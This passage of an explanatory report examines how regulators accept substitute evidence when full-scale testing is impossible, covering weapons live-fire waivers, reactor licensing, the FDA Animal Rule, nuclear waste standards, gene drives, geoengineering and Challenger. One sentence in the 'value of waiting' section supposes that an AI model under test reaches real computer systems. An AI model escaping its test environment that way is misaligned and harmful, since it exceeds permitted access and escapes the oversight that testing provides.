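The committee also found gaps in the substitute programme. Analysts treated fragments from a missile as separate hits, although some warheads throw them in a dense cluster. The contract's vulnerability limits did not account for the F-22's own missiles. The analysts also assumed the aircraft had only 60 per cent of its fuel left when hit, which reduced its calculated vulnerable area by 30 per cent. With more fuel on board, a puncture near an engine inlet could send fuel into the engine, and the committee wanted the Air Force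 to warn pilots of this. It recommended extra tests on the tail supports and, later, shots at large sections of production-standard aircraft.

Congress later permitted a retroactive waiver, which the department granted in 1997. Because of the delay, the public did not get the early notice that the law was meant to give. The delay probably did less harm to the engineering, because the Air Force was already testing the wing.

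The live-fire law covers need and authority in detail, specifying the official who can grant a waiver, the deadline, the required finding and the report to Congress. On similarity, it lists acceptable kinds of substitute test and requires realistic munitions, but it does not specify which parts to shoot at or how to work out the effect on the whole aircraft. It leaves margin and residual risk to the secretary's judgement.

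### Reactors without a prototype

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't require the builder of a new type of reactor to test a full-size prototype. The rule, Section 50.43(e) of its regulations, applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors the commission licensed before 1997, or that rely on simplified or passive safety features.

The first uses separate pieces of evidence, and the applicant has to show three things:

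1. Each safety feature performs as intended.
2. The effects of the safety features on one another are acceptable.
3. Enough data exist to check the computer programs used in the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

For the first two, the applicant can use analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. The data for the third must also cover an equilibrium core, the steady mixture of fresh and partly used fuel that a reactor reaches after several refuellings.

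The second route is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. A prototype could have an accident, so the commission can impose extra requirements on its site, safety features or operation during the testing period.

Westinghouse took the first route with the AP600, using experiments in facilities such as the quarter-height model at Oregon State University, and the commission certified the design in 1999. Nobody has built an AP600. Power companies run its larger successor, the AP1000, but they don't test its emergency cooling by breaking a main pipe, so predictions for the worst accidents still depend on scaled experiments and computer programs.

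Section 50.43(e) does not require proof of need, since an applicant who takes the first route never has to show that a prototype would be impossible or too expensive. It is unusually explicit about similarity, however, and its second requirement covers interactions, which tests of separate parts can miss. Other sections of the regulations address margin. For emergency cooling in ordinary water-cooled reactors, one accepted method requires the applicant to estimate the uncertainty in the calculation and show a high probability that the fuel will stay within fixed limits, including a maximum cladding temperature of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

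Part 53, a further set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology, took effect in April 2026. Section 53.440(a)(1) merges the two routes by letting the applicant combine analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. The applicant must consider how effects in one part of the plant influence another, and the conditions each safety feature will face throughout the plant's life.

### Credit for reactors tested by other departments

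The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can authorize some reactors without a commercial licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to create a faster approval path for designs that these departments had tested and that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". Under the order, the commission should consider only new risks, not those the departments had already addressed.

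On 2 April, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a proposal, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026), that would have added a third option to section 50.43(e), separated from the other two by the word "or". An application could meet it by including "consideration of relevant information" from a design that one of the departments had authorized and that had worked safely in tests, and by identifying how the authorization satisfied the commission's rules. Read literally, this option did not require separate evidence on each safety feature or on how the features interact.

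Beyond Nuclear (2026), an anti-nuclear group, and twelve other organisations filed joint comments on 4 May, the last day for doing so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the sceptics also included the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Oregon Department of Energy and New York State's energy research authority. Critics made three main objections:

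- Some of the departments' data might be classified, which could put it beyond independent civilian oversight.
- The departments accept different levels of risk and have different containment practices from those for commercial plants.
- The rule might lower safety standards.

The Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the proposal. Supporters generally called the traditional process slow and expensive. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) supported the proposal's aim but warned that the proposed path would succeed only if the commission visibly kept its independence.

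The commission released the final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, in October 2026. The rule moved the new option from the list in section 50.43(e) to a separate paragraph, 50.43(f). An applicant can use an earlier authorization to meet the existing requirements of section 50.43(e), but must connect the old evidence to those requirements. The applicant must also explain how any change in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the safety assumptions meets the commission's rules. The matching change to section 53.440(a)(1) keeps the duty to consider interactions and conditions over the plant's life.

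That is a substantial answer to the objection about lower standards, but the objection about independence is harder to settle with wording. The commission told its critics that nothing in the rule lets it skip an independent review, but in April it had said it expected not to repeat technical reviews the departments had done on the same matters. FedScoop also reports that the commission has been losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced. A regulator with fewer experts will find it harder to notice when another department's analysis does not fit a commercial plant.

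The rule also leaves open how long a demonstration reactor must run. A prototype under section 50.43(e)(2) has to cover equilibrium core conditions, but a demonstration reactor that shuts down before its first refuelling will not have reached them. It could still provide good evidence about startup, shutdown and heat removal, but poor evidence about parts that corrode or become brittle over decades. The applicant will have to fill that gap, and the commission's reviewers will have to check that it has been filled.

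ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* lists one likely source of applications as the Army's Janus programme, which in August 2026 awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors on military bases. The commission published voluntary guidance for applicants on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

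### The Animal Rule

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally has to show, in controlled trials on people, that the drug works. Testing a treatment for smallpox or nerve gas this way would mean infecting or poisoning volunteers. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve such drugs on evidence from animals.

The rule covers serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical, if trials after an accident or attack are not feasible, and if the company can't get approval by the ordinary route. The FDA then accepts animal studies as evidence of effectiveness when four conditions hold:

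1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that scientists have studied well enough for this purpose.
3. The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit that people need, usually survival or the prevention of severe illness.
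4. Data on how the drug moves through the body and acts there, in animals and people, make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

These conditions in effect list what makes a reduced-scale test similar to real use, in more detail than the other three laws do. The first and second concern the mechanism of failure, and the fourth is the rule that connects test results to people. The company must still test the drug's safety in people in the usual way. It must also study the drug in patients if an outbreak or attack ever makes that feasible, and state in the labelling for patients that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals.

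The FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat under its Animal Rule on 13 July 2018. Nobody had caught smallpox since the 1970s, and the virus does not cause a disease in animals that closely resembles the human one. The researchers therefore infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus, which are close relatives of the smallpox virus. Nearly all the untreated animals died, and most of the treated ones lived. About 360 healthy people took the drug in the main safety trial, and the company chose a dose that gave them higher blood levels of the drug than those that had protected the monkeys.

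The case looked good on paper, and a panel of outside advisers voted 17 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The later spread of monkeypox, now called mpox, among people gave researchers an unusual chance to test the drug in patients. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not make sores heal faster than a placebo, according to first results reported in August 2024. An international trial stopped enrolling patients later that year after a similar finding.

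The mpox trials do not prove that the drug would fail against smallpox. The monkeys had received a lethal dose of the virus into a vein and started treatment within days, whereas the patients were already ill and most would have recovered anyway. Only 1.7 per cent of the patients in the Congolese trial died, too few to show whether the drug saves lives. But the monkeys and the patients were infected with the same virus, so the results do weaken confidence that the drug's effect in animals predicts its effect in people. Governments that stockpile the drug have reason to look for a second one that works differently.

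The Animal Rule also covers need and authority, since it defines when human trials are unacceptable and leaves the decision to the FDA. It sets no number for margin or residual risk. Animal studies have to show that a benefit in people is "reasonably likely", and FDA officials judge what that means for each drug.

### Waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years

To test a store for long-lived nuclear waste at full scale, somebody would have to fill it and wait. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a standard for such stores in 1985 and revised it in 1993, in Part 191 of its regulations. The main requirement covers the first 10,000 years. Engineers add up the releases of each radioactive substance as fractions of its limit,

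R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + …,

where Q is the amount of a substance that escapes over 10,000 years and L is the EPA's limit for it. The store meets the standard if

P(R > 1) < 0.1 and P(R > 10) < 0.001.

For the type of waste in the only American store that the EPA has certified, the limits are 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of plutonium and 100 curies of americium for every million curies of long-lived waste. Releasing 50 curies of plutonium and 25 of americium for every million curies of that waste would therefore give R = 0.75. The EPA chose the limits so that, by its estimate, a store holding 100,000 tonnes of reactor fuel would cause no more than 1,000 early deaths in 10,000 years.

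The regulation states that proof that a store will meet these limits over such a long time is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". It instead requires a "reasonable expectation" that the store will meet them, based on the record before the deciding agency. The EPA avoided the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactors, because people associated it with more confidence than was possible here. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent other parts of the standard back to the EPA but accepted this one.

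The certified store is the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres under New Mexico. The salt slowly closes around the waste. The main long-term danger is that somebody drills through the store while looking for oil or gas.

To estimate that danger, the department's analysts simulated 10,000 possible futures, with boreholes at random times and places. They repeated this for 300 sets of values for uncertain quantities, such as how easily fluid moves through the rock. Each set produced a curve showing the probability of releases of each size. The EPA's criteria for the plant require enough curves that there is at least a 95 per cent chance of one being among the worst 1 per cent possible. With 300 random curves, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent. The average curve must also meet the limits with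 95 per cent statistical confidence.

This is the only one of the four laws that expresses residual risk as a probability, and its companion criteria come close to doing the same for margin. Their treatment of similarity is weaker because nobody can compare a 10,000-year prediction with the result. The EPA settled some unanswerable questions by rule. For example, analysts must assume that people will keep drilling at the average rate of the past century. This makes the calculation possible and stops each side from choosing its own assumptions about the future, but it gives little indication of what people will do in the year 9000.

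The 300 curves also share the same models, so they have the weakness that reviewers found in the nuclear weapons laboratories' estimates of uncertainty. The regulation tries to limit the damage from such errors with requirements that don't depend on the calculation:

- The store must have several barriers of different types, both natural and engineered.
- The operator must monitor it after closure, as long as this does not put the waste at risk.
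- The calculation can give no credit for guards or maintenance beyond the first 100 years.
- People must still be able to remove most of the waste for a reasonable time after disposal.

The EPA certified the plant in May 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999. The law requires the department to apply for recertification every five years. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed its contents with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. More than 20 workers received small doses of radiation, and the plant accepted no waste for about three years. The accident is weak evidence about the 10,000-year estimate, which covers the period after the store closes. But it came from an ordinary packing error at another site, a kind of event that a detailed analysis of salt and boreholes does not cover.

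The length of the test period is also a legal choice. For Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury reactor fuel, the EPA wrote a separate standard that also ended at 10,000 years. A court struck down that limit in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academies, which was to look as far ahead as the time of greatest risk. In 2008 the EPA extended the period to a million years.

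### Who checks the evidence, and what happens afterwards

None of the four laws requires anyone to estimate the chance that the safety argument is wrong. They rely instead on outside checks of varying strength. The EPA doesn't run the waste store it certifies, and the FDA doesn't sell the drugs. But the secretary of defense heads the department that is buying the weapon, and Congress receives the certificate without having to approve it. The F-22 got closer scrutiny only because the department had missed its deadline and needed a change in the law. The 2026 reactor rule falls in between, because the commission makes the decision but some of its evidence will come from departments that both sponsored and authorized the reactor.

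The laws also differ in what they require after approval. A drug company has to study patients when it can, and the waste store's operator must monitor the site and apply again every five years. The live-fire law requires no follow-up for a system that received a waiver, although the secretary's plan can include later tests, as the National Research Council recommended for the F-22.

| | Live-fire law | New reactor designs | Animal Rule | Waste standard |
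|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test normally required | Shots at the complete, combat-loaded system | No single test; a prototype is one of two routes | Controlled trials showing that the drug works in people | None; a full test would last 10,000 years |
| Ground for going without | "Unreasonably expensive and impractical" | None needed | Exposing volunteers is unethical and field trials are not feasible | Proof in the ordinary sense is impossible |
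| Replacement evidence | Shots at parts, simulations, combat data | Evidence on each safety feature, their interactions and the computer programs | Animal studies that meet four conditions, plus human safety and dose data | Simulated releases over 10,000 years, plus design and monitoring duties |
| Who decides | Secretary of defense | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FDA | EPA, for the New Mexico store |
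| When | Normally before engineering development | Before it approves the design or licence | Before the drug goes on sale | Before the first waste arrives, then every five years |
| Record | Certificate and report to Congress | Application and the commission's safety review | Approval file and a notice to patients | Application and published certification |
| Conditions written down | Need, authority, part of similarity | Similarity, authority; margin in other rules | Need, similarity, authority | Need, residual risk, authority; margin in the companion criteria |
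| Left mainly to judgement | Margin, residual risk, choice of parts to test | How much evidence is enough | Margin, residual risk | Similarity of the models to the real store |

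## Deciding when a safe test does not exist

The first of the five conditions, need, is hardest to handle when the only informative test would itself be the deployment. The Air Force could have shot at a complete F-22 if it had been willing to pay for one. But there is no separate planet on which to test a self-spreading gene drive or a layer of particles that cools the Earth. A test of either is likely to be too small to answer the important questions, or so large that it has the effects people feared.

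### Why a small release of a gene drive can spread

An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive reaches more than half by using CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching stretch of DNA from the other parent. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so the animal carries two copies. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut in another way and leaves a mutation that makes that stretch of DNA resistant, because the drive can no longer recognise it.

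Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled what happens after a small release. If P is the chance that the cell copies the drive, a carrier passes it to a share (1 + P)/2 of its offspring, which is 1 + P times the usual half. If f is the carrier's reproductive success compared with a wild animal's, a rare drive tends to spread when

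f(1 + P) > 1.

Suppose the drive reduces its carriers' reproductive success by 10 per cent and P is 0.5. The left side is then 1.35, so the drive at first becomes about a third more common in each generation. Laboratories had reported values of P between 0.37 and 0.99.

Resistance is a weaker safeguard than some researchers had hoped. In the model, resistant copies eventually replace the drive because they do not reduce fitness, but by then the drive has usually reached a large part of the population. With P at 0.5, it peaked at about 35 per cent on average. To keep the average peak below 10 per cent, more than half of the population's gene copies would have had to be resistant beforehand.

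Chance matters when only a few animals carry the drive, since they may all die before breeding. In simulations of 500 animals, releasing ten was enough to make invasion nearly certain. Species with many surviving young need larger releases, because a few lucky parents produce most of the next generation. For the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, the model's formula raises the release from ten animals to about 33, which is still tiny.

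Noble and colleagues then split the population into five groups of 100 and released 15 animals into one of them. If on average one animal moved between groups every two generations, the drive was almost certain to escape into another group. For an insect with a generation of about a month, that is six migrants a year. At much lower rates the drive usually died out before reaching another group. An island test site would therefore have to be extremely isolated, and biologists would have to show that almost none of the target animals leave it, whether by flying, drifting or being carried on boats.

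These results apply to gene drives that alter a population. The model does not cover drives meant to wipe one out, which may kill off their local hosts before reaching the next group. It also leaves out local ecology, and laboratory animals may mate poorly with wild ones. But Noble and colleagues varied how much the drive harms its carriers, the copying rate, family size and inbreeding, and in most cases the drive still spread widely.

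### Testing gene drives in stages

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies proposed that researchers move a gene drive through phases, from preparation and laboratory work to field studies, staged release and long-term monitoring. The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes has a similar sequence of indoor experiments, confined trials, staged open releases and surveillance. At each step, researchers and regulators decide whether the results justify continuing.

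Companies test drugs at reduced scale, which works because a trial on 3,000 people stays that size. Noble and colleagues argued that a field trial of a self-spreading gene drive might grow beyond the size its planners chose. They considered such drives best suited to uses meant to reach every wild population of a species, such as preventing malaria.

In 2016 New Zealand announced a plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned that a self-propagating gene drive used for this purpose could spread accidentally. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native to Australia, so a drive that escaped could destroy them in Australia, which wants to keep them.

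Designers have two main ways to make a trial containable. They can build a trait that disappears by itself. Oxitec released mosquitoes in the Florida Keys with a gene that kills female offspring and no drive attached. Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended* reports that the gene lasted only about three generations. Designers can also build a drive that spreads only above a certain frequency in the population, so a few migrants should not start an invasion elsewhere. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled toxin-antidote drives of this kind in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*.

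Both designs make the test less like the real use. The Florida trial showed that modified males fly around and mate with wild females, which is useful to know before releasing a drive in the same species. It could not show how far a drive would spread, how quickly resistance would appear, or what would happen to the rest of the ecosystem if the mosquitoes vanished. A trial of a threshold drive is good evidence for using that drive more widely, but weak evidence about a drive without a threshold.

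By 2026 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria, a research consortium, had shown that a drive that makes females sterile could control mosquito populations in large indoor cages over a year. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that in December 2025 the consortium published results for a second design, which eliminated caged populations by producing mostly males. According to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*, Target Malaria's staff also compare the lifespan, biting and insecticide resistance of modified and wild mosquitoes, and use mathematical models to predict what cages cannot show.

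UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reports that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Researchers in Uganda are studying a contained, male-producing mosquito line that has no gene drive. Burkina Faso suspended the project in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria said it had complied with the country's laws.

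### Cooling the planet as an experiment

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most studied method would spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets, as it does after large volcanic eruptions. Scientists can test the spraying equipment with a single aircraft or balloon and watch the droplets form over minutes or hours, but the effect on the climate is much harder to test.

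When new sulphur enters air that already contains droplets, some of it collects on them and makes them larger. Large droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight, so the same cooling would take more sulphur. Engineers can't observe this in clean air, and a lasting cloud of droplets would not stay in one place.

The other reason is that the weather varies too much for a small cooling to be detected. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree the next year. The eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 released 1.5 and about 2 million tonnes, and climatologists couldn't detect a climate effect from either. In climate models, a noticeable cooling takes about 5 million tonnes every year, an amount that may also weaken the monsoon rains that more than two billion people in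 Africa and Asia depend on for food.

Sceptics concluded in 2010 that "geoengineering cannot be tested without full-scale implementation". MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, checked this with a climate model. They simulated sunlight that dimmed and brightened in a regular cycle, so that researchers could look for a temperature signal with the same rhythm. The error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is

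σ = 1 / (s u √N),

where N is the length of the test in years, u is the change in absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre, and s is how strongly a quantity responds compared with its natural ups and downs. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. For a test of 1 watt, their values of s imply these durations:

| What researchers want to measure | s | Years for a 50% error | Years for a 25% error |
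|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rain and snow over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rain and snow in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

Halving the strength of the test quadruples the time it takes. MacMynowski and colleagues emphasise a gentler test, lasting a single decade at about a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. It could show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the climate's response over several decades is no more than 1.5 °C above the measured value. This limit is loose, because if the test gave 2 °C, the true figure could still be 3.5 °C, above the 1 to 3 °C that climate scientists then thought very likely. The test would mainly help to rule out extreme surprises.

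A short test can also mislead. Land cools faster than the sea, and the contrast between them drives the monsoon. In the model, a two-year cycle of dimming changed India's rainfall up to seven times as much per degree of global cooling as a slow, steady change did. Slow effects, such as shifts in ocean currents, would not show up at all. Because MacMynowski and colleagues dimmed the sunlight directly, their result does not show how droplets grow.

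Volcanic eruptions are a natural substitute for a test of geoengineering, much as cosmic rays are for a test of a particle collider. *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (Robock, MacMartin and colleagues, 2013) considers what scientists can learn from eruptions and from the bright clouds that form behind ships. But a volcanic cloud falls out of the air within a couple of years, so, like a short test, it can't show the effects of keeping a cloud in place for longer.

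The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that a test with effects large enough to detect worldwide could fairly be called "sub-scale deployment", and they thought it too early to begin one. They showed that a test between laboratory scale and full deployment would teach scientists something about the climate. But people in India would have to live with the test for half a century before learning roughly how it affected their rainfall.

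### Outdoor experiments in 2025 and 2026

Actual outdoor experiments are far smaller than the releases simulated in climate models. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office (POST), classes releases of between a kilogram and a tonne as small, and those of up to 1,000 tonnes as intermediate. Even a 1,000-tonne release would be only 1/5,000 of the amount released in one year in the models. ARIA, a British government funding body, is paying for five small outdoor experiments. No binding international framework covers such research, though existing laws may apply to particular sites or substances.

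Private companies have entered geoengineering. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them, although the amounts are too small to have a measurable cooling effect. Another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million. University teams in Britain and Sweden have cancelled outdoor experiments after public opposition.

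Small experiments can still settle some questions. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) interviews Dakota Gruener, whose organisation, Reflective, has catalogued the gaps in the science. They discuss a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Better measurements of droplets might narrow that disagreement, but they would not show how blocking sunlight would affect the monsoon.

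People draw opposite conclusions from this limit. Church (2026), a campaigner against geoengineering, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that governments should ban solar geoengineering because nobody can test its effects without large and prolonged use. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. A UN Environment Programme paper published in May also stressed how little small outdoor experiments can reveal, but it recommended more research. Church thinks such research will make the technology seem normal.

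### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that in important cases, uncertainty about how much a development will damage the environment is a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Once a valley is flooded, people can't restore it if they later learn that it was precious, so waiting for better evidence keeps the choice open. Keeping it open has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. This value comes from being able to use what one learns, so it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

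Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of containing a defect that would cost 1,000, and would bring a benefit of 10 a year. A safe one-year test would catch 80 per cent of defects. Waiting for the test costs 10, the lost year of benefit. It saves, on average,

0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16,

so the test is worth 6. If the chance of a defect were below 1.25 per cent, the same test would cost more than it saved.

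A test can itself cause the loss, such as when an AI model under test reaches real computer systems. In the example, each 0.1 per cent of this risk adds 1 to the average loss, so the test's gain of 6 disappears when the risk reaches 0.6 per cent. Above that, deploying without the test, or not deploying at all, would be better. Which of the two is better depends on how many years of benefit the system would bring, which the example doesn't include.

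These sums treat the danger of the test as separate from the defect, but an escape from a gene drive trial does harm only if the drive is defective. Let e be the chance of escape. Deploying at once leads to an average loss of 20. The trial leads to average losses of 10 from delay, 20e from defective drives that escape, and 4(1 − e) from defective drives that stay contained but whose defects go unnoticed until deployment. The total is 14 + 16e, which is less than 20 only if the chance of escape is below 37.5 per cent. Noble and colleagues' results would put the chance of escape far above that limit for an island that exchanges one animal with its neighbours every two generations.

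The example makes other simplifications:

- Somebody knows that the chance of a defect is 2 per cent. For a unique system, this number is usually what people disagree about.
- The test never condemns a sound system, and repairing a defect costs nothing.
- Delay costs one year's benefit and nothing else.
- Losing 1,000 is exactly 100 times as bad as losing 10. That is wrong for a loss from which nobody can recover, which should count for more.

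Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Otherwise, delay postpones the benefits without reducing the risk. So the case for holding back a gene drive is strongest while cage experiments, threshold drives and studies of wild mosquitoes are still producing useful results.

Waiting may also do irreversible harm. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and if a gene drive prevented one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. Warming also continues while scientists study ways to cool the planet. Arrow and Fisher's argument is clearest when doing nothing keeps every option open, as it does for the valley. When waiting also closes off options, the irreversibility of deployment no longer settles the decision, and one has to compare the losses from each choice.

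### Questions that science cannot answer

Often no one can measure the numbers in such a comparison. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such problems trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that people can put to science but science cannot answer.

Alvin Weinberg's "Science and Trans-Science" gives two examples of risks too small to test directly. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the roughly 150 millirems a year that regulators allowed would raise the rate by half a per cent, and checking this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take 8 billion mice. The second example is a reactor accident with a calculated chance of one in ten million a year. It would take 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years to expect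 one such accident, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

Weinberg also put large engineering works in this class. Engineers test jet engines at full size, but nobody builds a full-size trial copy of the Aswan Dam. Waiting a century to see how the copy aged would also be pointless.

He wanted scientists to answer every question they could and then admit where their knowledge stopped. For the remaining questions, he favoured formal hearings like those in American reactor licensing, where opposing experts question each other in front of a deciding body. He favoured ordinary politics where people disagreed about values. As evidence that public argument helps, he cited the strong containment buildings on American reactors. Soviet engineers, who faced no such argument, had long left them off some reactors because they thought a severe accident was not credible. He acknowledged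 that other differences between the two countries might explain this.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Waiting for more research can help only with the second kind. A few seasons of fieldwork could show how often mosquitoes leave a particular island, but until somebody removes a species from a continent, it may be impossible to know whether doing so will cause harm decades later.

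Wolf Häfele, a German nuclear physicist, thought that reactors had ended the old way of making technology safe, in which engineers let things fail and then improved them. Some failures are too large to learn from this way, so people have to argue about accidents that they must never allow to happen. Häfele's *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) uses the radiation debate to show how such arguments go on forever. Critics extrapolated from doses of 50 rem or more to calculate that if everyone in the United States received the permitted 170 millirems a year, about 4,000 more people would get cancer each year. No experiment could confirm the result at the lower dose.

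His solution, which he called embedding, was to compare the risk with one that people already live with. New rules had limited the dose to 5 millirems a year. Natural radiation averages about 120 millirems a year, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains adds about 50. By the critics' own method, exposure at the new limit would cause 120 extra cancers a year in a country that already had 300,000.

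Embedding gives people a sense of scale, but it doesn't show that they should accept a risk. Nobody decides to create natural radiation, whereas a power company chooses to build a reactor and profits from it. Embedding also needs a natural hazard of the same kind. Volcanic eruptions provide one for briefly cooling the planet, but there is no familiar natural rate to compare with the spread of engineered genes through a species.

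### Consent to an experiment on everyone

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from the idea that if people can learn a technology's effects only by using it, then using it is an experiment on the people it affects. Medical researchers need each subject's informed consent, but this rule is hard to apply to technology. Often nobody can list everyone a technology will affect, one refusal would block something that benefits millions, and the information people would need may not exist. Van de Poel therefore derived 16 conditions for experiments with technology from the principles behind medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices and treating them fairly).

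Several of them resemble the conditions for accepting a reduced-scale test. Researchers should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, they should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Others are about what happens once it has begun, and these are the hardest to meet here:

| Condition | A self-spreading gene drive | A climate test large enough to measure |
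|---|---|---|
| People can stop or change the experiment | Researchers can stop releasing animals, but the drive continues without them | Operators can stop spraying, but stopping a strong, long programme suddenly would bring rapid warming |
| It grows in deliberate steps | The drive may take the next step by itself | Possible, though each step may last decades |
| Democratic bodies approve it | A drive can enter countries that never approved it | No existing body can approve it for everyone |
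| Subjects can withdraw | People can't remove the drive from their surroundings | Nobody can leave the atmosphere |
| Harm is reversible, or victims are compensated | Altered genes may remain in the wild | The particles fall out in a year or two, but a lost harvest is gone, and its cause would be hard to prove |

Van de Poel says the list is "not intended as a checklist", although a strict reading would rule out both experiments. Each condition is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and saving hundreds of thousands of people from malaria might be such a reason. The weakness of this approach is that it gives no weights, so two people can apply all 16 conditions carefully and still disagree about whether to proceed.

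Approval is the most practical difficulty. American waiver laws name an official who can accept a risk for the United States, but Burkina Faso's decision to end its project doesn't keep out mosquitoes released by a neighbouring country. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate such releases. A regional agreement would come closer to meeting van de Poel's condition than any single government's permit.

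### Challenger: how accepting a risk can lower the standard

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger showed that staged testing and repeated approval can make a decision less careful, even though they are intended to prevent carelessness. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were meant to keep the burning gas inside.

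The Shuttle booster's design allowed for no gas damage to the O-rings that sealed its joints. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring that was 0.28 inches thick. Engineers at NASA and at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage, concluded that the ring would have sealed even with more erosion, and accepted the risk. In December 1982 NASA recognised that the second ring could not always serve as a backup, and in March 1983 it waived the rule requiring a backup.

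More rings came back damaged in 1984 and 1985. In April 1985 gas burned through one ring in a nozzle joint and damaged its backup. NASA then made the problem a formal bar to launching, but Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

The engineers argued that the rings had a margin of safety because a ring failed in tests only when it had lost about three times as much material as the gas had removed in flight. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that this misused the term. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times its load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect it to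 crack.

On the night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The evidence was stronger than the engineers showed that evening, since all four of the coldest earlier flights had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the other twenty.

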